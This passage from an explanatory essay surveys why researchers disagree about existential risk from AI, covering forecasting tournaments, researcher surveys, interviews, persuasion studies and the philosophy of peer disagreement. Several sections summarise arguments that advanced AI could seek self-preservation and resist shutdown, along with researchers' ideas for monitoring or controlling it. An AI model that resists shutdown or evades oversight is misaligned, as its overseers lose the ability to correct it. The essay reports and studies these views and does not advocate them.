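| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (end of project) | 0.12% | 20% |
| Any of the wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Rodriguez concluded from this that the sceptics mainly think things will take longer to go badly. That is partly right, but widening the range of outcomes narrowed the gap between the groups more than extending the time did. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the worried group's median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high, and over a thousand years it was only a third higher. So the groups roughly agree that there is a substantial chance AI will eventually cause some kind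 of disaster. The figures don't show that they agree about eventual extinction, because nobody can tell how much of the sceptics' 30% was for extinction rather than milder disasters.

The two groups also disagreed about what goals a powerful AI would have. The median worried participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. Sceptics accepted that an AI could develop a goal that killing everyone would help it achieve, but saw no good reason to think such goals more likely than the many harmless ones. Several sceptics still considered their own estimates alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

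### Who saw the progress coming

Nobody can check these forecasts for 2100, but by mid-2025 the tournament had produced answers to 38 of its 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

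| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had expected AI to win gold in 2035 and experts in 2030.

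Outside AI, the experts' greater optimism about technology made their forecasts worse. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts' error was larger. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either did no better than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change. The AI experts may have done better on AI because they understood it, or partly because experts in this tournament tended to expect fast progress and AI happened to progress fast.

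The machine-learning researchers in ESPAI also underestimated AI progress. In October 2023 they expected AI to take about 27 years to reach an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which were set in 2000 with a $1 million reward each. A proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, was made with AI in November 2026, three years after the survey. One early success doesn't discredit the forecast, because even odds by about 2050 allow for an earlier date, but the researchers were far off in the same direction as the tournament's participants.

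Being worried about extinction didn't guarantee better forecasts. In the 2023 project, sceptics gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, while worried experts gave 10%.

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same experts to track their opinions and check their forecasts as they come due. In one early survey, panellists estimated what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI had followed a slow, moderate or rapid path. The average estimate for the rapid path was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and later corrected the wording, since the two can differ a great deal. For example, a panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid.

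### Why good forecasts of AI progress don't settle the question of extinction

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. So even if the AI experts were closer on AI's abilities, that gives little reason to trust their 3% estimate over the superforecasters' 0.38%.

There is good reason to expect this, because how fast AI improves is only one step in the argument for danger. The other steps concern which goals AI systems will have, how people will use them and whether society can defend itself, and benchmark scores don't measure any of these. The invented sceptic answered Bengio's four questions with 10%, 30%, 10% and 90%. If she raised her first answer, the chance of cheap superhuman AI within ten years, to 90%, her estimate of the risk would rise ninefold, from about 0.4% to 3.3%,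 which is still far below her worried colleague's 57%.

Real superforecasters reacted similarly. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The later question didn't specify AI as the cause, so the true effect of the assumption may be smaller. On these medians, even a superforecaster who completely accepted the experts' view of AI progress would remain less worried than the experts were at first.

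In the 2023 project, whether AI produced novel mathematics would barely change either side's estimate of the risk. The median worried participant would put the risk at 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't.

Several sceptics in the 2023 project relied on the claim that AGI is harder to build than experts think and will take longer. The superforecasters' mistakes are a reason to raise a low estimate of extinction risk if it depends on that claim. They are a much weaker reason if the estimate depends on the difficulty of killing eight billion people, or on AI having no motive to do so.

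Waiting won't do much to settle the disagreement either. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% imply chances of 99.62% and 97% that AI won't cause human extinction by 2100. If it doesn't, that outcome will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03, far too little to show who judged the risk better. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030, and these are also mostly about topics such as AI progress, research spending and employment.

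## Studies of why researchers disagree

The 22 participants in the 2023 debate had weeks to learn the other side's case, but the two groups finished almost as far apart as they started. Most AI researchers have never studied the opposing case in that way. Many sceptics may not know the argument that AI is dangerous, and if so, explaining it to them would make the disagreement much smaller.

### Whether sceptics know the argument

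Field asked his 111 respondents how well they knew four terms from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

| Term | Meaning | Had at most heard of it | Knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | making AI reliably pursue what people want | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% | 23% |
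| Instrumental convergence | systems with very different goals all seeking self-preservation and power | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but this misstates his data. That 21% knew the term fairly well or well. Another 16% knew it a little, so at least 37% had heard of it. The full total also includes anyone in the remaining 63% who ticked "heard of it" rather than "never heard of it".

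Respondents who knew the terms tended to be more worried. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the differences in opinion. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between −0.04 and −0.40. Field also found that 29% of those who knew the term thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Only about 23 respondents knew the term, so the gap amounts to roughly three people.

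Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. The correlation can't show this, because people may have worried first and read the literature as a result. The same may be true of the ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines.

A person's job could also explain both the worry and the vocabulary. Safety researchers use these terms at work, and many presumably chose the work because they were worried. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded his survey. Their average agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. The sample included at most ten safety researchers, but if they knew "instrumental convergence" well and most other respondents barely knew it,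 they could account for most of the correlation even if vocabulary made no difference among everyone else.

The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine-learning concepts. A sceptic could use Field's reasoning to conclude that people worry because they don't understand how the systems work, but that inference would be as weak as Field's.

People can also know an idea without knowing the specialist term for it. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, while 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the term. At least 14% must therefore have accepted something close to the idea without really knowing its name. Specialist terms in machine learning can be unfamiliar too, and 43% had never heard of, or had only heard, the term "empirical risk minimization", a standard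 way of describing how systems learn from data.

### What researchers said when someone explained it

A better test is to explain the argument to researchers and ask what they think of it. For *Interviews*, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, talked to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates picked 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and found the other five through recommendations. The invitation didn't mention risk. About three quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

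In video calls of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented the researchers with two claims. The first was that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them.

Of the 95 people who responded to the claim about designers' intentions, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid. At least 18 did both, either because they changed their minds or because they were torn. A little over half of those who had never heard of AI alignment accepted the claim (30 people), compared with a little under two thirds of those who had, so earlier exposure made only a small difference. The other 40 respondents never accepted the claim, even though someone who believed it had just explained it to them in person.

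In a talk about the interviews, Gates described objections that help explain the disagreement. Some researchers expected engineers to solve the alignment problem in the normal course of developing AI. Others thought that developers would test systems before using them, or that "perfect alignment is not needed". Several pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Gates answered that most humans have far less power than a very advanced AI might, and that people are much more like one another than they would be like such a system.

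One objection to the claim about shutdown was that "we will be able to physically stop the AI". Another was that designers wouldn't give the AI a goal that led to such behaviour. Some people wanted one AI to monitor another, and a few proposed not telling the AI that anyone could shut it down. Gates thought a system that understood the world well enough to be dangerous would find this out.

Some interviewees accepted much of the argument but had other priorities. Seventeen said misuse was the bigger problem, and 11 thought advanced AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews, which may have made nuclear war seem more pressing.

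Gates had some sympathy for the objection that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until they are closer. People worrying about AI in the 1950s didn't know about deep learning, the method behind present systems, and could hardly have done much about its dangers. But this is a reason to wait only if powerful AI is far away. About nine months before the release of ChatGPT, about 22% of the researchers thought powerful AI would never come, most often because they couldn't see it happening given progress at the time.

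Opinions also varied with the kind of AI people worked on. Among 14 researchers in computer vision, 62% never called the claim about designers' intentions valid, compared with 31% of 16 in reinforcement learning, where systems often find ways to earn a reward without doing what the designer wanted. Perhaps people find the danger easier to believe in when they have seen a small version of it in their own work. But the groups are small, and the results depended on how the team assigned people to fields. In deep learning, the share who never called the claim valid was 55% when the team used people's interview answers to assign them and 35% when it used their online profiles.

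The counts are rough, because one person sorted most of the answers without a systematic second check and Gates sometimes skipped questions that seemed likely to frustrate the interviewee. They still show that many researchers had reasons for rejecting the argument after hearing it.

### Facts, forecasts and mechanisms

Most of those reasons are predictions about what engineers will do or how AI will behave. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) found the same pattern in public debate. The researchers used several language models to analyze interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which has had many guests from AI. The models extracted 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, compared the arguments for them in pairs, and identified the basic points on which each pair conflicted.

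| Kind of claim | Share of all claims in the arguments | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and mechanisms | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Present or past facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

Factual claims made up the largest share of what the guests said, but the two sides contradicted each other on facts only half as often as that share would suggest. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do today. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep pace, much as spam filters did, while Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and argues that an existential mistake leaves no second chance.

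The method is limited because guests on a popular podcast aren't typical researchers, and people don't always say on air what persuaded them. Language models also had to fill in premises that speakers left unstated, although two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers. Still, the finding fits the 2023 debate, in which the two groups also disagreed mainly about how events would unfold. If the finding is right, sharing more information about present systems will do less to resolve the disagreement than one might hope.

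In the study by Koçak and colleagues, a common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. A common optimistic argument was that, because people design AI, it lacks the drives that evolution gave living things. Field found two similar outlooks in his survey. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off and that the risks were overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to have a drive for self-preservation and to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

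These outlooks are sets of answers that often go together, and Field's respondents don't fall neatly into two camps. Some called the risks overstated but still wanted researchers to be concerned. A person may treat AI as a tool in one answer and as an agent in the next.

### Who goes into AI safety

People who work on AI safety know the arguments best, and they give much higher estimates of the risk than other AI researchers. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% among the 59 who agreed to share their answers.

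In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reported an earlier survey of specialists. He sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI and at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and received 44 replies. Both questions were about the chance that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In one, the cause was too little technical safety research, and in the other it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

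| Group | Date | Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning authors (ESPAI) | October 2023 | extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| AI safety leaders (summit) | February 2026 | extinction or disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| AI safety specialists (Bensinger) | May 2021 | much less valuable future, too little safety research | 44 | 20% | about 30% |
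| AI safety specialists (Bensinger) | May 2021 | much less valuable future, AI not doing what deployers intended | 44 | 30% | about 40% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Bensinger didn't ask about extinction, and one of his respondents noted that a future far better than the present could still be drastically worse than it might have been. The summit question covered every cause, and some people there counted loss of control as a catastrophe only if human values disappeared with it. It was also asked more than two years after the ESPAI survey, and AI had improved enormously in between. But the gap between medians of 5% and 25% is so wide that these differences probably don't fully explain it.

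Specialists may give higher figures because they have studied the danger, but people who already thought it likely may also have been more inclined to become specialists. This self-selection could produce a gap of about the observed size even if studying the danger changed no one's estimate. In ESPAI, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and the mean across all respondents was 16.2%. If the other 53% averaged 2%, the 47% must have averaged about 32%. A profession that recruited only from that 47% would start with a mean close to the summit's 34%.

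Nobody has measured how much of the gap arises this way. To measure this, a survey would have to ask people for their estimates before they chose a career and again some years later. Non-response bias may also have affected both surveys of specialists. Bensinger warned of this, and added that respondents' knowledge of his own high estimate may have influenced what they wrote.

The estimates of ordinary AI researchers are also subject to selection. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares note that career choice could bias these estimates downwards. Someone who thought AI was likely to end in disaster would have a good reason not to make a career of building it. The researchers at an AI conference are therefore not a neutral group to compare with the specialists.

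Specialists also disagree widely among themselves. Answers at the summit ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half fell between 14% and 50%. One of Bensinger's respondents gave about 2% for both questions, and another gave 98% and 96%. All of these people presumably know what instrumental convergence is, so if knowledge of the arguments determined how worried people were, they should agree much more closely than they do. Their views on timing don't explain much of the spread either. People at the summit who expected AGI sooner gave somewhat higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25.

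Specialists can misjudge their colleagues' views. In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a catastrophe from unsolved technical safety problems above 10%. On the most similar question in his later survey, 11 of the 19 respondents in that group (58%) did so. He thought that the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that he had been too confident.

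### Whether a text or a talk changes minds

An experiment can separate the effect of an argument from the traits of people who seek it out, and Field included a small one in his survey. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages and asked for their opinions before and after they read it. Three passages warned of danger: one by Stuart Russell, one by the software engineer Bill Joy, and one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of very rapid AI progress. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

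Respondents became slightly more worried after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and no passage was clearly more effective than the others. Field takes this as a sign that people hold stable worldviews and resist changing them, but his experiment is too small to support that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so only a large effect would have been detectable, perhaps half a point or more on a five-point scale. The reading also took less than fiveminutes. The lack of a clear effect is therefore weak evidence about whether a longer or better argument would work.

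Some comments suggest the passages annoyed people. One respondent saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others objected to extending a trend line into the future, and one asked why the same logic wouldn't imply impossibly small transistors.

Russell's passage got the best ratings of the four, but he ranked below several other writers in another study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* The machine-learning researchers in that study preferred three blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who works in their field, and tended not to like longer analyses by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith. The ranking combined how much readers liked a text, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. A researcher who has read one of the unpopular texts may think much less of the argument than one who started with Steinhardt, but none of these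 ratings measures whether anyone became more worried.

A live event at Harvard University in March 2026 did seem to change people's views. Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for about 13 minutes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after the event, and matched the two sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 attendees.

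People estimated the risk by choosing one of seven ranges. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one, and 54 stayed in the same range.

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
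| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their answers most, as one would expect if the unfamiliar arguments persuaded them. But the study had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions twice without hearing the talk. Having just heard the speaker make his case, some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted, even in an anonymous poll. Newcomers might be especially prone to this because their opinions are less settled. A sceptic who spoke equally well might have moved the same people the other way. The audience answered the second survey the same evening, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

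The decline among the self-described experts came from two people out of ten, so it could easily be chance. Their claimed expertise was in the arguments about AI risk, so they weren't necessarily AI researchers. A more useful result is that how much people had already heard about the danger had no clear relationship with their estimates before the event. However, they had all chosen to come to a talk about it, so the result may not hold for researchers in general.

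Gates's interviews involved people closer to the dispute. Five to six months later, 82 of the 86 researchers Gates contacted again answered a few short questions. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new in their work because of it. This follow-up also lacked a control group, and nobody asked which way their beliefs had changed. The interviews can't simply have persuaded people, because those who had rejected the claim about designers' intentions reported a lasting effect more often (about 60%) than those who had accepted it (45%). During the interviews, 13 people had said they might be willing to work on alignment, but none of them later reported doing anything new.

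An hour's conversation seems more likely to affect a researcher than five minutes of reading, though nobody has compared the two directly. Sceptics in the 2023 debate barely changed their views after typically spending 80 hours on it, but they had already taken part in a tournament on the same questions. Arguments probably have the most effect on people who haven't yet formed a view, but the persistent disagreement is mainly among people who already have one.

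### Explanations by motive

When a colleague hears the whole argument and still disagrees, researchers may suspect that something other than the argument explains the disagreement. Each side has such a theory about the other.

In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng asks why people who know AI well warn that it could cause human extinction, an idea he considers science fiction. He thinks they have incentives to do so. A large company can use the danger to argue for rules that burden its competitors, especially those that release their models openly. A founder can use it to impress investors, since a technology that could destroy the world would seem to be worth a lot. Warnings also attract attention and create business for firms that help others comply with regulation.

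Ng also proposes a psychological explanation that could apply to people with no financial motive. Someone gives a mild warning, receives praise and gives a stronger one. After a few rounds, they keep going because they want to be consistent with their earlier statements.

Other critics also question the motives behind warnings of extinction. Tim van Erven told Scientific American that vague talk of extinction serves as a "smokescreen" to draw attention away from other problems. *AI Risks* (2023) describes a debate among factions with mixed motives, some seeking business revenue and others concerned with national security. But not every sceptic distrusts the motives of those who are worried. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* describes the AI risk community as well-meaning and "not full of cynics and frauds", while expressing doubt about much of what its members believe.

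The opposite theory is that people have career and financial incentives to dismiss the danger. After Gates's talk, an audience member suggested that money, enthusiasm, press coverage and the culture of the field push AI researchers towards optimism. Gates agreed that they probably start out as optimists about technology, but said he hadn't adjusted the results for this and had been surprised by how many were worried. Bengio has said that motivated reasoning, or believing what one wants to be true, affected his earlier view of the risk.

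Both theories plausibly explain some people's views. But there is little direct evidence that either explains why researchers in general disagree, and the survey results fit neither very well.

The incentives Ng describes apply mostly to companies and public figures. Researchers don't attract investors or publicity by giving a high estimate in a survey, yet nearly half of ESPAI respondents put the risk at 10% or more. The wish to be consistent can't explain many of these answers either, since most respondents had never given a public warning.

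If pay and career interests led people to dismiss the risk, those who work for AI companies should give lower estimates than academics. In ESPAI, both groups gave a median of 5%. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27 out of 5), but fewer than 20 of them took part, so the difference could be chance. Gates's team found that researchers who accepted both claims in the interviews had noticeably higher h-indices, a measure of how much others cite someone's papers. If success in AI made people unwilling to see its dangers, one would expect the reverse. These comparisons aren't decisive, because academics in AI also have reputations and grants that depend on the field, and a bias that everyone shares wouldn't show up as a difference between groups.

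What people want from AI is correlated with what they believe about it. Field asked when humanity should build AGI. Those who answered "soon" averaged 3.4 out of 5 for the statement that people can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, and those who answered "never" averaged 1.8. People who want the technology may be thinking wishfully, or people who dislike it may be rationalising. The pattern could equally be reasonable, since anyone who believes AI can be turned off has less reason to wait. Answers collected at a single time can't distinguish between these explanations. It would be more informative to follow researchers as they move between universities, AI companies and safety organisations, because whether they regularly change employers before they change their opinions would be evidence for one explanation or the other.

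Knowing why someone holds a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. A founder who profits from warnings may be right about the danger, and an engineer with valuable shares may be right that it is small. Ng himself writes that the motives behind a particular person's actions are hard to guess, and that he prefers to argue about the merits of policies.

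## How far a worried researcher should defer to colleagues who disagree

If many able colleagues know the same technology as a worried researcher but think the danger much smaller, their disagreement may be evidence that she has made a mistake. She can't dismiss it just by finding a motive for their doubts. Philosophers have argued about the strength of such evidence since the early 2000s. They mostly discuss "epistemic peers", people who are about equally likely to judge a particular question correctly. The conciliatory view is that she should move her opinion towards that of a peer who disagrees, while the steadfast view is that she may keep her opinion if she reasoned well in the first place.

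### The case for moving towards a peer

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends splitting a restaurant bill. Both work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. When they have disagreed before, each has been right equally often, and neither is unusually tired tonight. Christensen thinks the friend who got $43 should clearly become less sure of that answer, and should probably consider the two answers about equally likely.

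The first friend can't argue that the other must have made a mistake because the answer is $43, since that sum is what they disagree about. Under Christensen's rule, people should judge who is more likely to be wrong without relying on the disputed reasoning, though they may consider things like tiredness or a poor record.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that people should give the judgement of someone they consider equally reliable the same weight as their own, because doing otherwise leads to absurdity. Suppose two friends think they are equally good at judging which horse won a race. They often disagree, and nobody tells them the results. If one of them is 70% confident that she is right each time they disagree, then after many disagreements she will be almost certain that she has the better record. She will have concluded that she is the better judge just by comparing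 her opinions with her friend's.

Christensen allows an exception when one friend in the restaurant says each share is $450, more than the whole bill. The other friend can largely ignore that answer, because comparing a share with the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the first friend evidently hasn't done it. A worried researcher may feel the same about a colleague who says people can just unplug a dangerous AI, but the colleague may find talk of extinction equally ridiculous. Elga points out that when each person finds the other's answer insane, and each has sometimes been right in such cases before, they should again give both answers equal weight.

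The main difficulty for this view is what Elga calls "spinelessness". Intelligent people disagree about nearly every hard question in politics, philosophy and science, so giving all their opinions equal weight seems to rule out firm views on any of these questions.

Elga replies that people in such disputes rarely count each other as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls and whether rights matter much in ethics. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about the related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion.

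That lets people keep firm opinions, but it makes the view far less demanding. A worried researcher could say that her sceptical colleague is not her peer because he is wrong about whether AI will have goals and how soon it will be powerful, and he could say the same about her. Each would then listen mainly to people who already agree, and Elga accepts that the people we count as peers tend to share our views. In the AI dispute, the related questions are steps in the argument, so a fair test of who is better placed to judge should set them aside along with the conclusion.

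Conciliation can also undermine itself. Philosophers disagree about it, so a supporter who meets enough able opponents ought to lose confidence in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) notes the reply that this could make the view hard to believe without making it false. Christensen joked in an interview with 3:16 AM that he is probably "a bit more confident in Conciliationism" than the view allows.

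### The case for trusting good reasoning

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence people started from. He imagines two peers whose shared evidence supports only 30% confidence in a claim. Both misread it, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%, and they split the difference at 80%. The equal weight view counts 80% as reasonable for both, although neither has a good reason for it. Two researchers could talk each other into unfounded alarm this way if both are worried, or unfounded calm if both are sceptics.

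On Kelly's "total evidence" view, a reasonable opinion depends on both the original evidence and what other people made of it. He doesn't think good reasoning entitles anyone to ignore peers. In another of his examples, a mathematician finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to her colleagues one at a time, and each independently rejects it. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain, even though she is right.

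A proof is about the strongest evidence anyone can have. The argument that AI is dangerous is weaker, because it rests on a chain of judgements about systems that don't exist yet and about how companies and governments will behave. So even on Kelly's view, disagreement should lower the worried researcher's confidence more than the mathematician's.

This view is hard to apply because people can't easily tell whether they are the one who reasoned well. Kelly answers that someone who correctly recognises what the evidence supports has better grounds for believing they have done so than someone who is mistaken, even if both feel equally sure. He may be right, but this is little help to a researcher deciding what to think, because she will also believe she has recognised what the evidence supports if she has misread it.

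### From 30% to 17.5%, 13% or 5%

Suppose a researcher puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 30%, then learns that the median estimate in her field is 5%. If she treats the field as a single peer and averages the two probabilities, she gets 17.5%.

She could also take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.4286, and 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.0526. The geometric mean is the square root of their product:

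√(0.4286 × 0.0526) ≈ 0.150

Turning these odds back into a probability gives 0.150 / 1.150, or about 13%.

An advantage of the second method is that if she and the field both learn something that doubles their odds, the geometric mean of the odds doubles too, whether they combine their opinions before or after the news. With plain averaging, she would get 29.8% by combining first and 27.8% by combining afterwards. But if one member of a group answers 0%, the geometric mean is 0% whatever the others think. Elga doesn't choose between the methods, and he warns that equal weight doesn't in general mean simple averaging.

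The result also depends on whom she compares herself with:

| Group | Its median | Average of the probabilities | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 15.2% | 3.9% |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | 5% | 17.5% | 13% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | 27.5% | 27% |

These medians are for somewhat different outcomes, since the superforecasters' figure covers only extinction and the safety leaders' covers every cause. Still, the choice of method matters most when the other group's estimate is far from the researcher's own.

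A worried researcher who treats the field as one person with an opinion of 5% is also making a choice. If she instead gave everyone who answered ESPAI's plain extinction question the same weight as herself, she would end up at their mean of about 16%.

A worried researcher who deferred fully to the field's median estimate would move to 5%, and so would still not be dismissing the risk. Deference would also require sceptics to raise their estimates. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% and gives the field's median the same weight as their own estimate would rise to about 2.6% using the arithmetic mean, or 0.7% using the geometric mean.

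Hinton made a similar adjustment in 2024, lowering his estimate from above 50% to between 10% and 20% to account for people who were less worried. An equally weighted average of 50% and any lower figure is at least 25%, so by that method he gave the others' views more weight than his own. With the geometric mean of odds, equal weights would produce his new estimate if the others were at roughly 1% to 6%. A researcher whose 30% estimate already accounts for colleagues' views shouldn't adjust it for them again.

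### When a thousand opinions count as a few

Elga accepts that one person's judgement should count for very little against 99 peers who have each assessed the question independently. Kelly agrees that enough independent opinions will outweigh the original evidence. In a field of thousands, Elga and Kelly would therefore give nearly the same advice, if the researchers are peers who made up their own minds.

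Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, shows why the second condition matters. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more from a follower's, because the follower would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong. Suppose expert X believes a claim, and then expert Y agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

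P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false).

If Y always follows X, this ratio is 1/1, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds. The same is true if Y follows X 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. If Y would agree 80% of the time when the claim is true but only 40% when it is false, Y's agreement doubles the odds. Y can add evidence without working in isolation, by checking X's reasons and being able to spot a mistake.

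Kelly gives an example from philosophy, his own field. G. A. Cohen noticed that nearly all the philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those who trained at Harvard rejected it, as their leading teacher did. The number of philosophers on each side would therefore have largely reflected how many students each university had trained.

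Researchers who have barely thought about AI risk may have picked up their view of it from a supervisor or over lunch, and safety researchers may have picked up theirs from a few influential authors. A survey's median doesn't show how many independent judgements it reflects, so a worried researcher should give less weight to how many people hold each view, including her own.

### Whether machine-learning researchers are peers on this question

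The Stanford Encyclopedia lists factors that make someone more likely to judge a question correctly, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and freedom from bias. Peers don't have to be equal on each of these if the differences cancel out.

Machine-learning researchers are as able as their worried colleague and may know present systems better than she does. But many have never studied the arguments about catastrophe, and those who have studied them most are self-selected, so neither group is obviously better placed to judge the risk. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts in general are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If that holds here, it weakens the authority of safety specialists and their critics equally.

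Goldman proposes five sources of evidence for a novice who has to choose between experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what others think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that he has novices assess the experts rather than the issue because experts' training makes them much better able to judge the issue. A worried researcher is only partly a novice. She can assess technical claims herself, but she may be close to a novice on how armies and governments will behave.

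Most tests for deciding which experts to trust come out roughly even on AI risk. Goldman suggests checking whether only one side can answer the other's objections, though he warns that a smooth performance may only show debating skill. In the 2023 debate, neither side persuaded the other. More researchers give low estimates of the risk than high ones, but some of them may be repeating each other. Credentials don't help much either, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award and disagree about the risk.

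Financial interests can distort research. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In the AI dispute, people on both sides have something to gain. Goldman adds that a bias is hardest to detect when a whole field shares it, since each expert a novice consults will confirm what the last one said.

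He thinks track records may be the best evidence. Most people can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in 2130 today, but anyone in the right place on the day will be able to. No one will ever be able to check a prediction of human extinction that way, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters' accuracy on questions that had been settled was almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-term risk.

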